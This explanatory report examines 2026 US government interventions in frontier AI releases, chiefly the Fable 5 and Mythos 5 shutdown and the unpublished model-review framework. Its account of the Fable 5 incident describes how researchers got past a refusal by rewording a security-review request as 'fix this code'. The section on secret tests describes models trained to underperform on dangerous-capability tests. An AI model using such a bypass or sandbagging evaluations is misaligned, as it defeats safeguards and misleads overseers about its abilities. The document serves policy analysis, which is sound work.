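# Government intervention in frontier AI: how to avoid secret, improvised and partisan decisions

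## What government intervention in frontier AI means, and three ways it goes wrong

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They can write, program and operate software across many fields. For most of the technology's history, the companies that build these models decided when to release them and to whom. In 2026 the US government began to intervene in those decisions. An intervention is a government act that delays, restricts, stops or sets conditions on the development, release or use of a particular AI model.

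An intervention targets a particular model. A law that puts the same duties on every developer is ordinary regulation, and it becomes an intervention only when an official applies it to one model. A company's own decision to hold back its model is not an intervention either. Legal form is irrelevant, so a telephone call counts if the company changes its release because of it.

### From a request for testing to a halt in training

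At the mild end, a government asks to examine a model before release. In May 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations of their models before deployment. Such evaluations are barely an intervention unless the release has to wait for the result.

Delay and restricted access often come together. In late June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*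 that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public. Choosing trusted partners is a safety measure, but it also gives the chosen organisations an advantage. For example, only banks on the list can use the model to find holes in their own software. OpenAI complied, but objected that keeping such tools from ordinary defenders leaves critical infrastructure more exposed.

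The excluded party can also be another government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

A recall withdraws a model that people already use, as in the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mistakes do more harm in a recall because customers have built their work on the model and lose access to it immediately.

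The most severe step is halting training, which stops a model before it exists. Officials then have no model to test and must base their case on forecasts or earlier models. In the United States, a halt is still only a demand. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

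### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. British government testers then ran their own trials, described in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of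 ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, weakly protected systems but not whether the model could take over well-protected ones. Sceptics, whose case the research group Epoch AI examined, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. Even on a cautious reading, a private company now held a tool that could break into real organisations, and the US government had no settled procedure for deciding what to do about it.

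President Joe Biden began to create a standing reporting duty in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Under the order, the Commerce Department was to require companies developing powerful "dual-use" models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. Until the department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting clause required companies to provide information but left release decisions to them. The order listed automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a danger, and Mythos Preview turned out to be good at both.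 President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months before Anthropic's announcement. That June the Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute, and Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The testing agreements followed in 2026, and on 2 June that year Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new models. Officials might have known no more about Mythos under the Biden rules, since Anthropic was talking to them anyway, but the repeal removed a standing duty to report and a threshold that applied to every company.

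### The public bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the Commerce Department's civilian AI testing body. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include no power to block a release. The longer name follows Trump's September 2026 instruction that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

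The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service, part of the Defense Department. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", which are designated for early government access because of their hacking ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. Much of the trouble in 2026 comes from how powers and skills are divided among these three American bodies, because the bureau has the quickest means of compulsion while CAISI has the public expertise in testing.

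The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, gives advice, and tracks the models' progress in hacking to help governments prepare. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which passes advice to businesses. The institute's early access to models depends on the goodwill of American companies, and a third party can easily disrupt it, as the White House request of September showed. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a statute with written duties and penalties.

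### Secrecy, reactivity and politicisation

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey called the US actions of June "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions": they followed no stated standard, came without public reasons and gave nobody a way to predict the next one. His complaint combines faults that need different remedies. Publishing a biased decision does not make it fair, and a government can write a rule in advance and still keep it secret.

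Secrecy means that the affected company, the legislature or the public cannot learn the rule, the reason or the outcome of a decision. An outsider can test for it by checking whether each audience can find out each of these. Often a decision is secret in some of these respects but not others. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its framework for testing new models in August 2026 but did not publish it, so the public cannot learn the rule. After the June shutdown, everyone knew the outcome, but Bailey noted that weeks later the government had given no official notice of what triggered it or why it ended.

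Reactivity means that officials choose which rule to apply and which power to use only after the event that prompts the decision. Comparing the dates shows whether this happened. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August to define a covered frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the government restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. A government can respond to an event without this fault if it has already settled its rules and powers, as a fire brigade decides who drives the engine before a fire.

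Politicisation means that the outcome depends on who the company or official is, not on what the model can do. The test is whether the decision would stand if the evidence stayed the same but the names changed. Outsiders cannot run this test directly, so they look for pairs of similar models that officials treated differently. Bailey offers a possible pair. Anonymous officials attributed the action against Anthropic to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, yet the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been on the market since October 2025. The difference in treatment needs an explanation, but it does not prove bias, because a weak safeguard matters more on a more capable model. It is also not politicisation when an elected president makes the rules stricter for everybody.

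Who employs the testers is weaker evidence of politicisation, but worth watching. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that findings might be altered or muted, while others thought the centre would gain standing and money. The move would show politicisation only if results began to vary with the company under test. Outsiders could not detect that without seeing the results, which is one reason secrecy is a problem.

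A decision can have one of these faults without the others, as some invented cases show. Suppose a government laboratory finds at nine in the morning that a new model will break into hospital networks for anyone who asks. By six that evening, the regulator suspends the model under a two-year-old statute and posts a one-page order that names the statute, describes the danger in general terms and expires in fourteen days. Posting the order makes the decision open, even though it was made within nine hours.

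A decision can be secret, partisan or improvised without having the other two faults. A security agency might put every developer's models through the same classified test, with the same pass mark, for a year. If a model fails and the agency makes the company withhold it without the legislature or the public ever finding out, the decision is secret, but it follows a rule. A minister might announce on television that a company must wait three months under the published criteria, after approving a party donor's model with identical scores. That decision is partisan, even though the minister concealed nothing about it. A parliament that meets the weekend after a serious attack, debates in open session and restricts all models above a threshold it has just invented is improvising, but its decision is neither secret nor partisan.

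### Good reasons for speed and confidentiality

Attackers can read public notices, so an order that described exactly how to get past a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) would help them do it until the developer closed the gap. Publishing details of unrepaired software flaws carries the same risk. Anthropic faced this problem in April with the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It gave technical details only for flaws that were already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about a text but lets anyone check later that the text has not changed. A government could do the same with the evidence behind an order, so that people could still check it once it no longer had to be confidential.

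Developers want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, and one who knows the questions can train a model to answer them wrongly while it keeps the underlying skill. This is a fair argument for the classified hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It justifies keeping the questions secret, and perhaps the exact cutoff score, but it is a much weaker reason to hide who applies the test or what happens when a model scores too high.

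Harm can also come within hours. The law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded from the British trials of Mythos Preview that attacks which took skilled people days can now take hours, which shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. No one can hold a month of public comment while an attack is under way. This urgency supports a quick first order, but it does little to justify still using emergency procedures in the third week. It is also a reason to write the rules beforehand, since officials lose hours if they must first look for a legal power.

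### The eight elements of an intervention

Bailey asks the government to settle who makes the decision, what evidence it requires, how much warning a company gets and how the company can contest the result. He also wants a response ladder, a list fixed in advance that matches each level of severity to a government action. A fuller breakdown has eight elements, which officials can either settle before an emergency or leave undecided.

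| Element | What has to be settled | Failure it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding or event starts the process | Reactivity |
| Evidence | What officials must know about the model, and who tests it | Politicisation |
| Legal power | Which law permits the act, or whether it is only a request | Reactivity |
| Decision-maker | Which office decides, and who can overrule it | Politicisation |
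| Reasons | What explanation officials give, and to whom | Secrecy |
| Time limit | When the measure ends unless someone renews it | Reactivity: a hurried choice becoming permanent |
| Appeal | Who can review the decision, and how quickly | Politicisation |
| Publication | What the public learns, and when | Secrecy |

The GPT-5.6 request shows how many of these an informal approach can leave empty. The trigger and the evidence were reportedly a view among officials that the model was about as capable as the Anthropic systems already under restriction. The decision-maker was "the White House", with no specific office named. A request needs no legal power, and without an order there was nothing to expire or appeal against. OpenAI could only hope for a wide release "in the coming weeks". It got one, but the government gave no official notice of why.

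## The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar request, and the Commerce Department responded with a legal order. The order is better documented than the OpenAI request because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed three dated letters, and reporters obtained copies of all three. The government's actions are therefore fairly clear, although its reasons are still disputed.

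### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the company and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified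 the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

Objections came two days after the launch. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Accounts of what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government conflict, and the blogger thezvi collects them in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. A White House official told *Wired* that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable's weaknesses, but the *Financial Times*'s sources understood that he had raised broader worries about frontier models.

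On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The company kept them online. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign destination or to any foreign national, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This was an is-informed letter, and lawyers question whether export law allows one for a model that people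 use over the internet.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. Fable 5 was offline by about ten that evening, though the company's other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. But the government seems to have wanted a total shutdown too. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model could not be out at all. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If people familiar with the call remember it correctly, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans as well.

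### Eighteen days of private talks

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the ban, and soon about 100 had signed. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. The administration refused, and one official called the idea "completely illogical".

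In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement. He did not mention Fable 5, so the more dangerous model came back first. That makes sense if the worry was about unknown users, because officials could approve each organisation on the list.

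On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether in a third letter. According to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman and a summary by DW, the letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, the two models the order had covered. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments.

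Anthropic also publicly promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how severe a jailbreak is. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again to a set of American organisations, but international partners were still waiting for access.

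### Two accounts of the bypass

Anthropic gave its account of events on the night of the order. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, published the government's account on X the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the government's account.

| Point in dispute | Sacks and officials | Anthropic |
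|---|---|---|
| What the bypass did | It broke the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities | It got the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it |
| How serious it was | Serious, because it made a cyberweapon usable | Minor: it turned up a few simple, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, also find |
| What Anthropic did about it | Amodei declined either to fix it or to withdraw the model | A narrow jailbreak does not justify a recall, and by that standard no company could release a new model |
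| Why the government acted | Reluctantly, and for no reason connected with earlier disputes | Through a misunderstanding |

The most detailed description of Amazon's experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it all for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote the repairs (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). The researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. In principle, an attacker could do something similar with other people's software by comparing the repaired code with the original to find the flaw. Moussouris answered that defenders need the model to do this, and that Anthropic could not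 block it without making the model worse for them. She is not neutral, because Anthropic chose her, but thezvi had seen nobody dispute her description.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration produced nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence about whether the same trick might release more of the underlying model's hacking ability, as the officials feared.

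Thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Testers would search real, unpatched software for a vulnerability that Mythos found and weaker models missed, without being told where it is. Some would use Fable with Amazon's wording, and others would use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable users did no better than the others, it did not. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither its account nor Sacks's describes a trial of this kind.

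Officials have a better case about how the company responded. Anthropic trained a new classifier during the talks and says it now blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, so the company could do something about the bypass after all. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Even thezvi, who thinks that no jailbreak took place, believes the company should have taken Fable down while it argued. But the fix took more than two weeks of work, and the Friday deadline was 90 minutes, so the only way Anthropic could have complied in time was to withdraw the model.

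Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The rumour may stem from an earlier incident. According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, officials had worried some weeks before about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. They considered export controls then too, but held off when Anthropic ended the company's access.

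### What officials left unexplained

Lutnick warned in his first letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He gave no basis for this concern, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. He also did not describe the bypass. Anthropic had to work out from conversations which finding the government meant, and then obtained a report that it believed was the source.

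On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing information. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had carried them out, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had held every model to one standard. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. When the order ended twelve days later, Lutnick announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He did not explain in the announcement what had changed since 12 June.

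Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

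Kessler's answer seems inconsistent with what is known of CAISI's opinion. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on 12 June, Lutnick overrode his own experts or relied on something else. The order may instead have had a sound technical basis that later tests overturned, if the researchers changed their minds after it was issued. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which left little time for a new evaluation. Publishing the date and conclusion of CAISI's assessment would show which explanation is right without revealing how to bypass the safeguards.

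On 3 August, five senators asked many of the same questions again in a letter to six senior officials (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for the standards, the legal authorities, the officials responsible and the criteria for lifting a restriction, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. They also asked how the administration records the model changes it informally asks a company to make.

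### The cost to users, staff and defenders

Customers lost Fable 5 within hours and without notice, three days after many of them had started to build on it. One customer, a small legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government. The damage to confidence is harder to measure. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the experts' letter, told *The Verge* that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. The five senators pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. A share price can rise for many reasons, but the backup contracts are also consistent with lost confidence, since a buyer who has seen one model withdrawn without notice has reason to keep a second supplier.

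Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use the company's two best models until the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule can defeat its own purpose, because it may lock out researchers who would repair the fault.

The shutdown perhaps hurt security researchers most. For two weeks, organisations with access to Mythos had to stop using it to check their own software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that the time left for this work was already short. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies lost the same help. Some of the harm outlasted the order, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Over-cautious models can also push defenders to use other models.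 The senators cite a company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, which had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because an American one refused too many of its requests.

Still, the order may have prevented harm. Nobody has reported an attack that used Amazon's technique, and Anthropic had not heard of one when it shut the models down. But the model had been public for only three days, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence of what would have happened in a longer release.

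### Was the decision secret, reactive or partisan?

The outcome was public from the first evening, but the rule and the reasons were not, and most of what people know about the letters comes from leaks. Sacks did offer a public explanation within a day, and officials had reason to keep the bypass confidential at first. That reason no longer applied once Moussouris had published the technique, which she did by 15 June. The secrecy went well beyond what security required, because protecting the bypass was never a reason to withhold the standard that Lutnick used or the name of the office that assessed the model.

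The government has a good defence against the charge that it was merely reactive, at least for the first day. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and no government could have finished the definitions it called for by 12 June. Officials had an existing tool they could use at once, they asked before they ordered, and they ended the ban in 18 days. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, presented the speed as an achievement. Yet the government had known since April what a Mythos-class model could do, and it had already considered export controls on Anthropic over the South Korean company. It had several weeks to write down when it would use them. Instead, an unnamed official told Axios after the shutdown that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. That rule is usable, but a named official should have announced it before the government applied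 it.

The charge that the order was politically motivated is the most serious and the hardest to prove. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer may have contributed to the order. If a reviewer's supposed party loyalty affected the decision, the decision was partisan. But the claim about Moussouris rests on one anonymous source, and Hegseth did not sign the order.

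The government's best defence against the charge of favouritism is how it behaved on other occasions. The same administration left Anthropic alone when it gave way over the South Korean company, and officials also restricted a model of similar strength that OpenAI produced two weeks after the shutdown. An official told Axios that they did not regard other models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. This suggests that the order punished a refusal and that any company that refused would have received one. Even if the administration did not favour one company over another, the result would still have depended on whether the chief executive agreed to a request that had no legal force. OpenAI's case also cannot show whether officials would have treated a rival's refusal the same way, because OpenAI agreed.

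## The unpublished US process for reviewing new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave his officials 60 days to write a regular process for reviewing powerful new models. They finished on time, but the White House has shown the process only to a small group of companies. Outsiders know about it only from the order itself, leaks, and a list of the documents that the government refused to hand over in a lawsuit.

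### The procedure in the executive order

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to develop a benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They must also decide how high a score makes a model a covered frontier model. Both the benchmark and the threshold are classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

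A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same authority sets the standard and checks models against it, which leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch its mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Some of these already do classified work, so the tests could stay secret.

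If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If officials then ask the developer to keep the model with those partners, the order sets no time limit. The developer and the government choose the partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for the choice.

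Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under the first, the section does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause applies only to that section, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws, and Lutnick could turn to export controls ten days later without contradicting it. Under the second, the order gives no one a right that a court could enforce, so a developer could not sue officials for keeping its model beyond the 30-day limit.

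Officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had called off a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text, PBS reported. He told reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The unsigned draft, which Gizmodo published, already used the term "covered frontier models". A shorter review puts developers at less of a disadvantage in a market where rivals launch new models every few weeks, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it may be too short to find the risks it is meant to detect.

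### Officials chose customers before they had rules

Officials were already deciding who could use new models while the agencies were still writing the framework. In late June, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 customer by customer, a phase that lasted two weeks according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, points out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. The delay was short, but OpenAI would have had no deadline to rely on if officials had wanted more time.

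Constantin reported that by mid-July the White House was choosing who could use new models from Anthropic too. In early August De Mooy said roughly 100 organisations had been approved, with no published criteria, and called the list an industrial policy without accountability. Researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. Officials could defend a list of hospitals, banks and power companies, since the order's stated purpose is to protect such organisations. But outsiders can't check whether officials kept to that purpose without seeing the criteria or the names.

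The best evidence of how officials choose who gets early access to new models comes from a lawsuit. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director had to describe each record it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies, consisting of 27 emails and one letter from the Commerce Department. They identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the office. It seems that a developer proposes its customers and officials reply with the names they accept.

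The earliest of these messages is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and the latest is from 17 September. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so, and they continued for at least six weeks afterwards. This is evidence that customer-by-customer approval was not just a temporary measure for one difficult summer.

Officially, the government does not approve releases. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House calls the whole arrangement voluntary. That position, read narrowly, is consistent with the messages, because clearing a bank to use a model early is different from permitting its public launch. The difference may matter little to a company that wants to sell to that bank now.

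### What is known about the August framework

The framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is a seven-page document dated 31 July. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only participating companies will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

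OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft even earlier and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In these tests, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results.

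People briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. That account differs from the order in several places.

| Point | Executive order, June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
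| Who decides | The NSA director, after consulting others | Various officials, with no single office in charge of the review |
| What the government receives | Access for up to 30 days | The same, preferably to a version close to the one for release |
| Protection of the model | Left for the framework to settle | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model |
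| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

The accounts of who decides may be consistent, since the NSA director could designate a model and a wider group could review it. But a developer that disagreed with the outcome would not know which official to persuade. The security measures are sensible because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a government collection of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

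The most contested part is the exemption for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would concentrate on the best American products and leave out these cheaper models. The practical case for the exemption is that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But a developer who can withdraw a closed model cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so if an open model ever reached the threshold, a review before release would matter more for it than for any closed model. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), the administration was already considering in August whether to extend the framework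 to open models.

### The civilian testers stop publishing

Until June, outsiders could learn something about new models from CAISI, which had published more than 40 assessments. Days after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing them until the order was in effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Companies would still submit models, but most of the results would stay inside the government.

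The order also leaves CAISI without a role of its own. It mentions CAISI's parent body, NIST, only in requiring the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. A Commerce spokesperson declined to explain this to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Putting the NSA in charge of hacking tests is reasonable, as it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. But the public lost independent results at a time when the main alternative was the claims of developers, who can profit from making their models sound powerful. CAISI's general findings about models already on the market had little to do with the secret benchmark, so officials could have held back the sensitive reports and let CAISI publish the others.

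### Attempts to get the framework released

Both left and right have called for the framework to be published. On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump. They welcomed the administration's work on AI but wrote that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Semafor reported that the pressure had grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI released its Astra model.

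Others tried the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a request and told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the framework. It wanted a fast answer, but the agencies did not respond, and it sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". New models were already going through the review, and Congress had to decide as early as 30 September whether to renew legal protections for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information on software flaws.

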